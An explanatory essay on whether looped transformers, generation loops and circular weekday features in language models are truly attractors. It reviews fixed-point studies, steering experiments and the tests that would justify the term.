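A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before producing output, so it has the repeated update that a standard forward pass lacks. Text generation is also a loop, because each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. Both loops can have attractors. The reported ones are mostly single fixed points or short cycles, and none is a ring of fixed points that a model uses to store a value.

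### Which looped models settle

In most looped language models, a few ordinary layers first turn the text into vectors. The looped block then updates a state repeatedly, and a few more layers turn the final state into a prediction. One pass through the block is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

where h contains the vectors at all token positions and e is the output of the first layers. The layers inside the block have different weights, but the block as a whole is the same map F every time, and e does not change. Fixed-point analysis therefore applies to h, as it does to a recurrent network with a constant input.

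In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on 256 math word problems. For each layer in the block, they measured how far its output in each loop was from its output in loop 128.

| Model | Layers in the block | Loops in training | Receives e at every loop | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
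| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |

Only the loops before 128 are informative, because at loop 128 the distance compares a state with itself and must be zero. In three of the models, the distance fell quickly and then stayed low, whereas Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's steps from one loop to the next also became small, but small steps don't guarantee that a state settles. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit.

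A few tokens in Huginn never settled. Some orbited and others kept sliding in one direction, as Huginn's developers had already observed. Blayney and colleagues classified about 0.02% of tokens this way, or 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's character preceded the problem. They set the thresholds by eye, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such tokens were rare at every threshold they tried.

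Extra loops can also make answers worse. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that, on the same kind of problems, Ouro's accuracy after eight loops was 20.5% below its peak. They reduced the drop to 8.3% by training the model toward stable fixed points. But stability alone doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They also trained small looped models to add four-digit numbers, and in some designs the state stayed bounded but settled where the answers were wrong.

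### Why a settled loop looks like a cycle

If the whole block has reached a fixed point, the state still changes from layer to layer inside it. Take a block of two layers acting on a single number:

Layer 1: x ← 0.5x + 1

Layer 2: x ← 0.5x + 4

Starting from 6, layer 1 gives 4 and layer 2 gives 6 again, so the value is 6 at the end of every loop but alternates between 4 and 6 when read after every layer. The cycle also attracts other starting values. Starting from 10, the values at the end of successive loops are 7, 6.25 and 6.06, so each loop removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 6.

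Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, if a block of k layers maps a state to itself, each layer's output also repeats on every pass, so the state goes through k points (some of which may coincide) in a fixed order. In the retrofitted Llama, a plot of the last token's state shows it following the same closed path on successive loops.

This path looks like a circular feature, but a position on it indicates which layer has just run, not which day or month the text mentions. It also differs from a limit cycle in continuous time, where a push can leave the state permanently ahead of where it would have been. Here, the order of the layers determines when the state reaches each part of the path.

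### The input chooses the resting place

The three models that settled all receive e again at every loop, a technique called input injection. To separate its effect from other differences between the models, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer blocks with and without it. Every design was unstable without injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but not the one that used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps.

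Injection also makes the fixed point depend on the input, as *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) treats this dependence as a requirement. A contraction that always converges is easy to build, but it is useless as a model if it reaches the same state for every question.

This dependence can produce something that looks like a ring attractor and isn't one. Suppose a loop applies

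h ← 0.5h + e

where e is one of seven points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, one for each weekday. For a given day, the only fixed point is 2e. If we run the loop for all seven days and plot the results, they lie on a circle of radius 2, and each one attracts nearby states. Now take the state for Monday and move it to Tuesday's place, 1.74 away, while the input remains Monday. The distance from Monday's place halves at every loop and is down to 0.05 after five. A ring attractor would have left the state at Tuesday.

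To call a circle of weekdays in a looped model a ring attractor, researchers would have to show that every point on the circle is a fixed point under the same input. If they found only that the model settles at a different point on the circle for each weekday, they would have seven fixed points under seven different inputs.

The measured rate of forgetting doesn't settle whether these models have attractors. In the retrofitted Llama, each update includes multiplying the old state by a matrix whose largest eigenvalue has a magnitude of 0.48. On its own, this matrix would erase any stored value within a few loops, but the attention and MLP layers could restore a direction that it shrinks. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) found that in small networks where the corresponding figure was 0.90, the leading eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the full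 update could still reach or cross 1.

### Models trained to reach equilibrium

In May 2026, two groups published models that treat a fixed point as the answer. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, call theirs Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y₀, and a smaller module refines it:

y(t+1) = T(y(t) + y₀)

The refinement stops when the next update would change y by less than a set fraction of its length, or when it reaches a step limit. In a small version of the model, 99.7% of tokens converged within that limit. When the module received y₀ only at the start, so that later updates didn't depend on the input, 12.4% did.

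Their 770-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.2 on the Lambada language test, compared with 22.4 for a standard transformer of the same size. (Perplexity is lower when a model gives the correct words higher probability.) It also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text, which scored 17.3, although the larger model was slightly better on ordinary validation text. A 27-million-parameter version, trained on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, solved 91.4% of very hard Sudokus and 93.1% of hard mazes, while a standard transformer of that size solved none.

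The name "Attractor Model" is reasonable, but convergence alone doesn't fully justify it. The model uses a solver that combines several earlier states to reach a fixed point faster than plain repetition would. Like the search used on recurrent networks, this solver could in principle stop at a fixed point that does not attract nearby states. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training discourages this, because the exact training signal contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point, and this factor grows without bound as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. However, they trained the language models with an approximation that needs less computation and leaves the factor out.

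The same factor makes this method a poor fit for ring attractors. J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the ring, so I − J has no inverse and the exact training signal does not exist. The stability training of Yang and colleagues also works against a ring, because it pushes the eigenvalues toward values at which all small displacements decay, including those along the ring.

Training also brought the first transformer's proposed vectors so close to the fixed point that skipping the refinement loop hardly affected the results. In the largest model, the proposed vectors were about as good as the refined ones.

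In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) give a puzzle to a small block that updates its state repeatedly while the puzzle stays available as input. In training, they start the state at random points and add a little noise at each step, so that the correct solution becomes easy to reach from many states. At test time, they can run the model for longer, or run it from many starting points and keep the run whose state is changing least at the end.

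| Model | Hard Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 42 different layers, each applied once | 2.6% |
| 2 layers, applied 21 times | 32.6% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 16 iterations | 86.4% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 64 iterations | 93.0% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 64 iterations from each of 128 starts | 99.8% |

*Each iteration of the Equilibrium Reasoner contains many passes through its layers.*

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because both models evaluate 42 layers in total. The model with different layers fitted the training puzzles almost as well as the one that repeats its layers, but it rarely solved new ones.

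Huang and colleagues started the model from 512 random states and followed each run, which gives better evidence of attraction than a single run that comes to rest. For some puzzles, nearly all the runs reached the correct solution, but for others, some runs settled on a wrong answer, which Huang and colleagues call a spurious attractor. They use "attractor" loosely, for any stable long-run outcome, including small regions in which the state keeps moving.

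Each Sudoku puzzle has one solution, and a good equilibrium model reaches it from almost any starting state. A ring attractor instead preserves information about where it started, which a head-direction circuit needs because it has to keep whichever angle it last received.

### Does the remaining motion do any work?

Looped models often oscillate as they approach their answer. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (October 2026), Park and Rusch tested whether this oscillation contributes to the computation in two puzzle-solving models. In the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), the state jumps from one side of its resting point to the other. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, it spirals toward it, typically turning by about 4 degrees per step.

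Near the solution, the oscillation mainly delays settling. Suppose it shrinks by 5% per step while everything else shrinks by 20%. On its own, the rest of the state would fall to 1% of its starting distance from the solution in about 21 steps. If the oscillation keeps disturbing it, the whole state needs about 90 steps. When Park and Rusch removed the oscillating part once, close to the solution, the model settled sooner by roughly the predicted amount and gave the same answer.

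Halving the oscillating part of every update in FPRM, starting before the answer had stabilised, lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate had no clear effect. Starting the halving after the answer had stabilised did not change accuracy. The early oscillation therefore seems to contribute to accuracy, although the size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points).

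### Has anyone found a ring of fixed points?

Park and Rusch also built a model that comes close by design. It treats each token's vector as a list of complex numbers, which can all be rotated by the same angle. Rotating the input to an update rotates its output by that angle, and the model's answer does not depend on the angle. Every settled state therefore belongs to a circle of equivalent states for each token.

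If someone turns one token's state by 15 degrees, it stays 15 degrees ahead at all later steps because nothing in the model corrects the shift, while the rest of the state converges. This is the stability pattern of a ring attractor, or of a limit cycle if the angle keeps changing, and Park and Rusch report that the angle often does. But the model's answer is the same at every angle, so it cannot use the angle to remember something like a weekday.

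Kim comes closer to testing memory. The networks had to decide whether a number was positive or negative and, in some trials, keep that decision after the number was removed. All of them reached perfect accuracy. Among ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, seven had two stable states when the evidence was weak, one for each decision. The other three had only one, so presumably they passed because the trial ended before the decision faded.

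The networks with two stable states also differed in how they reversed a decision when the evidence turned against it. In five, the stable state for that decision merged with a saddle and vanished. In another, the state remained a fixed point but stopped attracting nearby states, which circled it about once every 42 steps as long as the contrary evidence was weak enough. That motion resembles a limit cycle, but it does not store an angle.

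Two stable states are enough for a yes-or-no decision. A similar experiment could train a looped transformer to hold an angle after the input disappears, but none of these studies did so, and none reports a ring of fixed points that holds a value. Even a network trained this way would probably have only an approximate ring, like the slightly altered ring models of Ságodi and colleagues.

### The loop through the text

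A standard transformer has a different loop, in which each token it writes becomes part of its next input. If the surrounding program always picks the most probable next token, the text so far determines everything that follows. If the program samples from the model's probabilities instead, the text so far determines only how likely each continuation is.

The program usually also stores the keys and values that the attention layers computed for earlier tokens, to avoid repeating the work. These are part of the state if a researcher has altered them. Otherwise the model could recompute them from the text, so the text alone fully describes the state.

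This state grows by one token at each step, so it never repeats exactly and cannot have a fixed point unless we ignore part of it, for example by looking only at the last few hundred tokens or at the topic. If the model could read only a fixed number of recent tokens and the program always picked the most probable next one, the text would eventually start repeating, because there are only finitely many passages of that length. Any deterministic rule on a finite set ends in repetition, so this alone would not show that the repeated passage is an attractor. Researchers would also have to find that similar texts lead to it.

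Very little of the model's internal activity returns to the bottom of the stack. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the residual stream at one position holds thousands of numbers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* gives the example of someone who takes a fishing pole and drives to "the bank". If the model identifies this as a river bank at layer 6, layers 1 to 5 cannot use that result when processing the next word, because each layer can attend only to what earlier tokens contained at the same depth. In one exchange, a Gemini model gave advice about footwear for a river bank and then wrote that the bank probably had a cash machine.

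Looping the layers doesn't remove this restriction. A looped transformer still processes the tokens of a text in parallel, and more loops only make the stack taller. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* contrasts this with a design in which deep layers at earlier tokens send signals to shallow layers and every layer keeps updating. It suggests such a model may have attractor dynamics across the whole text.

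A model can get round the restriction by writing its conclusion down, because the words then enter at the first layer. But it may not use them. In a number-guessing game, a Gemini model wrote in its reasoning that its secret number was 42, then replied "lower" when the player guessed 42.

So moving a circular feature's vector from Monday to Tuesday at layer 20 affects the shallow layers on the next pass only if it changes the chosen token. The altered vector can still affect deeper layers at later positions through the stored keys and values, but, as with a stored count, its persistence would not be evidence of an attractor.

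### Paraphrases that alternate

Some tasks replace the text at each round instead of adding to it, which makes fixed points and cycles easier to define. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on. The wording often settled into a cycle of two versions, A and B, even though there are many ways to express the same meaning. If P is one round of paraphrasing, P(A) is close to B and P(B) is close to A, so each version is roughly a fixed point of two rounds.

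The cycles persisted when the researchers made generation more random, and when they alternated between prompts or between models. Random word choices disturb the text, so the first result is some evidence that the cycles attract. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to models favouring certain phrasings and reinforcing those phrasings at each round.

These cycles concern wording. If someone changed "Monday" to "Tuesday" in one version, later versions would presumably keep "Tuesday", since a paraphrase should preserve meaning. The text would then store the day as one of seven words, and the model would not need an internal ring attractor because it reads the day again each round.

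### The "spiritual bliss" attractor

The best-known use of "attractor" for a chatbot's behavior is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' capabilities and safety. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended instructions, such as that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to gratitude and to spiritual or poetic themes. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached subjects such as cosmic unity, and some consisted largely of emoji or empty space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

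Similar endings are weak evidence of an attractor, because these conversations also began in similar ways. Tests in which Anthropic gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, are more informative. About 13% of those conversations reached the same state within 50 turns, so conversations that start differently can also end up there. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

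"Attractor" here refers to a range of topics and styles, since the transcript itself keeps growing and never returns to an earlier state. The natural test would be to change the subject after a conversation has reached that range and count how often it comes back. Even a reliable return would only show a pattern in what the two copies write to each other, not whether the layers of either copy return a displaced vector to a circle.

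## What would calling a circular feature an attractor predict, and do the predictions hold?

If the weekday circle in a language model were a ring attractor, later layers would act on it roughly as the fly's compass circuit acts on its bump of activity. Applied to a transformer, the criteria that neuroscientists use for brain circuits become four predictions:

1. If someone pushes a vector off the circle, later layers bring it back.
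2. If someone moves a vector along the circle, it stays at its new place, even if that place is between two days.
3. The vector keeps its place on the circle after the input that set it has gone.
4. The circle is the same whatever the rest of the text says.

Here, later layers stand in for later times. This is a loose use of "attractor", since a standard transformer never repeats a layer, but it makes the claim testable. Each prediction could also hold without any attraction, so each experiment needs a control.

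### Steering along the circle and across it

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, to find the best way to steer a model rather than to test for attractors. Steering means changing a model's internal vectors to change its output. They compared the usual method, steering in a straight line, with steering along a curve.

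They gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the vector in layer 28 of 32 at the last token, just before the model answers. They reduced the vectors to 64 principal components, averaged the vectors for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) through the seven averages. The curve passes exactly through the averages, but its shape between them comes only from the fitting method.

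They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, using the probabilities of the seven days and the total probability of all other words. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between the internal vectors had a correlation of only 0.89 with distances along the output curve.

They steered by moving the vector from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. They then scored each path by how far its outputs were from the output curve. A low score means the outputs resembled those the model gives without steering.

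| Task | Questions | Score along the curve | Score in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Friday moved the probability smoothly through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Steering in a straight line tended to make the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a continuous quantity, the average of a series of numbers. Steering in a straight line pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it.

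### Does a vector pushed off the circle return?

The straight path gives a rough test of error correction because it passes inside the circle. If the days are evenly spaced, Monday and Friday are 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the path between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre, in a direction between Saturday and Sunday. Layers that strongly corrected errors would push a vector at the midpoint back out to the circle, and the model would answer "Saturday" or "Sunday".

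Goodfire's summary of the study, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, makes the result of straight steering look like stronger evidence against correction than the paper's own figure supports. The summary calls the result noisy, with predicted tokens that "aren't even days of the week". In the figure, unrelated words together had more probability than any single day only "at times", near the middle of a path. Even then, the most probable single word could have been a day. If the unrelated words shared 40% of the probability and Saturday and Sunday had 30% each, the unrelated words would lead as a group, but each could still be less probable than either day. On much of the straight path, the model seems to have gone on naming days.

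A simple calculation can reproduce both the jumps and the unrelated words without any correction by the later layers. Suppose each day's score is how far the vector points in that day's direction, and an unrelated word always scores 3. If Monday scores 10 at Monday's place, Tuesday and Sunday score 6.2 each there, and Monday is about 1,100 times as probable as the unrelated word. Saturday and Sunday score only 2.0 each at the halfway point between Monday and Friday, so the unrelated word is 2.7 times as probable as either. If the unrelated word scored 1 instead, a day would be the most probable word along the whole path. It would be Monday for the first 36% of the path and Friday for the last 36%, with Sunday and then Saturday briefly in between.

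The unrelated words therefore count against strong correction after layer 28, but the inference has several limits.

- Only about three layers remain. If each removed 30% of the distance to the circle, the vector would get from 22% to 73% of the radius. If each removed 10%, it would reach only 43%. The experiment could easily miss weak correction, and it can't detect correction in earlier layers.
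- An attractor only has to draw in states that start close to it, and the middle of the path is a long way from the circle.
- The vector halfway along is artificial. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that vectors assembled from a sparse autoencoder's directions lacked the surrounding region of stability that real ones have. A network might correct small errors in natural vectors and still fail on artificial ones.
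- The two kinds of steering differed in more than their path. Straight steering replaced the whole vector, while steering along the curve changed only 64 components and kept the rest of the question's vector. Some of the gap in the scores may come from this.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a smooth series of outputs and searched by computer for internal vectors that would produce it. The search started from the straight line but ended on a path much closer to the fitted curve (an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line). This is another hint that later layers don't pull vectors back to the curve. If they did, many paths off the curve would have produced the same outputs, and little would have pushed the search toward the curve.

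A proper test would make a small push at an early layer. For example, a researcher could move Monday's vector outward by 20% of the radius and measure, at every later layer, the full length of the difference from an undisturbed run. This needs three controls:

- A push of the same length in a random direction would show whether the layers shrink everything.
- A push of the same length along the circle would show whether they treat the circle differently, since a ring attractor should preserve that push.
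- An untrained network would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues found no stable regions in such networks.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for weekdays. Engels and colleagues came fairly close when they placed the vector at layer 5 of Mistral 7B at points from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This result is consistent with correction of the radius, but the simple scoring rule above also predicts it, because doubling the vector's length doubles every day's score, so the same day still scores highest.

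The evidence of correction is better for other features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated vectors at layer 2 toward various directions, without changing the vectors' length, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. In six models, small rotations had little effect. The models were more sensitive to rotation toward a direction that stands for one concept, such as wealth or gender, than toward a mixture of two such directions.

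They model the effect of a push as depending on aᵖ + bᵖ, where a and b are its components along two equally sensitive concept directions. If p is 2, only the push's length matters. They measured p as about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. At p = 2.3, a push split equally between the two directions has to be about 5% longer than a push along one of them to have the same effect.

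This resembles a ring attractor, since movement along a feature passes through more easily than other movement. But the difference is small, and the listed concepts do not include the days of the week. Attention could also produce some of the stability without correcting anything. Shinkle points out in a forum comment that softmax gives almost no weight to an item whose score is far below the others. If the only other item scores 6, raising an item's score from 0 to 1 increases its weight from 0.2% to 0.7%, while raising it from 5.5 to 6.5 increases its weight from 38% to 62%. Small pushes may therefore have little effect because they barely change the next layer's attention weights.

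### Does a vector moved along the circle stay there?

To test this, a researcher would move Monday's vector to Tuesday's place, and to places between the two, then follow its angle through the later layers. The researcher would first have to erase any other information about Monday that the token's vector holds outside the plane of the circle, because later layers could use it to restore the original day. Engels and colleagues did this by setting everything outside the plane to its average. The vector could also keep its new angle because the layers don't act on it, so a stable angle supports a ring attractor only if displacements off the circle shrink in the same layers.

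Shifting a representation along the circle from one day to another has an effect that lasts long enough to change the model's answer, as Engels and colleagues showed for Monday and Friday. But seven separate point attractors, one for each day, would give the same result, so positions between days are a better test of whether the whole circle is an attractor.

Steering along the curve changed the output smoothly at layer 28, but in steps when Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment at layer 2. As they moved the layer 2 vector round the circle at a constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only when the model chose a word. The smooth result at layer 28 seems to favour a continuous ring, but it may only mean that too few layers remained to alter the vector much.

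They also used Jacobians to measure how strongly a very small push at layer 2 affected a late layer. The table shows how many times stronger the effect was between days than at a day.

| Model | Push along the circle | Push toward or away from the centre | Push in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

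*The random directions are at right angles to the space that contains the circle.*

A perfect ring attractor would have a value of 1 for pushes along the circle, because it would not favor any angle. The values for Llama and Mistral are what we would expect if each day weakly attracted nearby vectors. The attraction could be very weak, since a difference of about 5% per layer would compound to Llama's value of 3.71 over the 26 layers between the push and the measurement.

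Day names are separate words, so the choice of a word might have caused the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear. A more serious limitation is that they pushed the vector at the weekday's token but measured the effect at the sentence's full stop. The effect there could be weak because attention passed on little of the push, rather than because the layers corrected it. The ratios also compare places on the circle with one another, so they don't measure whether a push shrinks in absolute terms.

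Even if a vector stayed halfway between two days, it is unclear what that position would represent. Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between days represent the time of day, using unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's vector up to halfway toward the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction that separates "late" from "early" and lies off the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

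### Does the day survive without its input?

An experimenter studying an animal's brain can remove the input by turning off the light or holding the animal still. A transformer has no exact equivalent, because the word "Monday" stays in the text. But a researcher can stop later tokens from attending to "Monday" after a certain layer and check whether their activations still encode the day of the week.

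The control has to account for the fact that the residual stream preserves anything that no layer overwrites. One way is to halve the vector's component in the circle's plane and check whether later layers restore it. Another is to add an arbitrary vector that the model has no use for. If that vector lasts as long as the representation of the day, then the day's persistence isn't evidence that the model actively maintains it.

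In ordinary text, little information about a weekday spreads to the tokens after its name. Gupta and colleagues could seldom read the day from those tokens better than chance, and at layer 28 the circle there had shrunk to about a tenth of its radius. A head-direction circuit keeps its bump of activity at full height when the landmark disappears, but a transformer can leave the day at its own token and use attention to retrieve it at a later token when needed.

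When the model answers questions about weekdays, it fetches the day from the weekday's token. Steering at that token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22. Steering the answer at the last token had no effect until layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

Even where the model needs the day or month, it doesn't keep that information for long. Feucht and colleagues transplanted the part of the vector that holds the starting month, such as August, from one question to another at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, this changed the answer as expected in nearly every case. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower. They interpret this as the model having "consumed" the month to compute the sum, whereas a memory circuit would have kept it. At the token "August", the circle remains visible across the layers, but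 the residual stream would preserve it even without a memory circuit if nothing overwrote it.

### Is it the same circle for every input?

If a circular feature is an attractor, activations from different kinds of text should move toward the same circle. A researcher can test this by fitting the circle separately in each kind of text and comparing its position, size and orientation. Similar circles are only weak evidence of attraction, because the word "Monday" enters the first layer as the same vector in every text. To control for this, the researcher can check whether differences between the circles shrink from layer to layer, which attraction would cause but a shared starting vector would not.

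In the web text that Gupta and colleagues examined, the preceding words shift the whole circle and sometimes resize it. The shifts were still large at layer 28, so if the layers were drawing vectors toward one fixed circle, they had made little progress by then.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Happens*, fitted shapes to models' representations of dates and times. They found that the shape also depends on the task and the prompt, differing, for example, between prompts that focused on months and prompts that focused on seasons. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by how many days the model had to add. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a curved cylinder. The model's answers were less certain when it had to add more days.

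The circle may also differ between layers, in which case the layers wouldn't be pulling a vector toward the same target. When Engels and colleagues fitted a circle directly at layer 8 of Mistral and used it to change the day at layer 6, it had almost no effect. The circle they found with a sparse autoencoder at layer 8 did work at layer 6, so nearby layers seem to share a plane, though not every method finds it.

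None of this would rule out calling a brain circuit an attractor. The mouse's ring of head-direction states also grows and shrinks in non-REM sleep, but neuroscientists have separate evidence that the activity stays on a ring even when there are no landmarks.

### Is it harmless to use the word loosely?

The best reason to call these circles attractors is that the word suggests experiments. It prompts a researcher to push the vector and see where it goes, whereas "circular feature" only describes a plot. Fernando and Guitchounts's teleporting experiment came from this way of thinking. Kelly argues more broadly in *Compression Dynamics Control* that researchers need the vocabulary of dynamical systems to ask whether a mode of behavior is harder for a model to leave than to enter, or whether the model's state depends on the path it took.

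Neuroscientists also accept approximate attractors. If a fly's compass counts as a ring attractor even though it drifts, it may seem pedantic to reject the term for a transformer's circular feature because the match is imperfect.

The comparison with the fly is not quite fair, though. In the fly, the approximation is about how long the bump stays in place, which researchers have measured. For the weekday circle, nobody has yet measured how much of a push off the circle remains after ten layers, or how far a vector between two days drifts over those layers. With those measurements, "attractor-like between layers 5 and 15" would be a reasonable approximation. Without them, "attractor" is only a hypothesis, which researchers can test without calling the circle an attractor.

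The drawback of calling a circular feature an attractor is that readers will infer memory and error correction. An engineer who believes that later layers correct displaced vectors might steer a model too hard. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes the opposite in its model of steering, where larger pushes move vectors further from where they normally lie and make the output worse. In the main example in *Shape Happens*, adding noise to the part of the vector that contains the fitted shape lowered accuracy from 81% to 45%, while noise elsewhere changed it by no more than half a percentage point. This shows that the layers did not preserve the value, but it doesn't rule out a ring attractor, which would not undo noise along the ring.

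Someone who expects a memory may also look for a circuit that sustains its own activity. They would then miss that the line-break count and the weekday both depend on attention to earlier tokens.

### Descriptions written by language models

Models have too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers often show a language model texts in which a feature is active and ask it for a short description. To score the description, they give it to another model, which uses it to predict how active the feature will be in new texts. The closer the predictions are to the real values, the higher the score.

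This score can't distinguish "a ring attractor for the days of the week" from "a circular feature for the days of the week". Both descriptions imply that the feature will be active at "Monday" and inactive at "window", and that Monday will lie between Sunday and Tuesday. If the second model makes the same predictions from both, they get the same score, even a perfect one. "Ring attractor" also implies something about what happens after someone changes the vector, but the test doesn't include such changes.

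The describing model may even be biased toward the stronger phrase. Its training data probably includes many neuroscience papers that describe a ring of activity as a ring attractor, and the scoring would not penalize borrowing the term. One remedy is to also score descriptions on how well the second model can use them to predict the results of interventions, such as whether a vector moved 15 degrees past Monday will still be at that angle ten layers later. A simpler remedy is to tell the describing model to use words for movement, such as "attractor", "stores" and "corrects", only when it is given the results of an experiment in which someone moved the vector.

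People who write about these features could follow the same rule. In the table, m and n are the first and last layers over which researchers measured the effect.

| What researchers have shown | Words that it supports |
|---|---|
| The vectors for the seven days lie in order around a loop | "Circular feature" or "circular representation" |
| Moving a vector to another day's place changes the answer to match | "A circular feature that the model uses" |
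| Vectors gather at the seven days, and the places between them have no meaning of their own | "Seven states arranged in a circle" |
| Vectors occur at every angle, and the angles between two values have meanings between them | "A continuous circular feature" |
| Different vectors get closer together from layer to layer | "Convergence between layers m and n" |
| Later layers shrink a push off the circle, and the controls rule out rescaling and other copies of the day | "Error correction between layers m and n" |
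| Later layers also move a vector between two days toward the nearer one | "Like seven point attractors between layers m and n" |
| Later layers shrink pushes off the circle but preserve pushes along it, at every angle | "Like a ring attractor between layers m and n" |
| A model that repeats its layers settles at a different point for each day in the text, and nearby states return to that point | "A point attractor for each input" |
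| A model that repeats its layers can rest at any angle under the same input, and nearby states return to the ring | "Ring attractor" |
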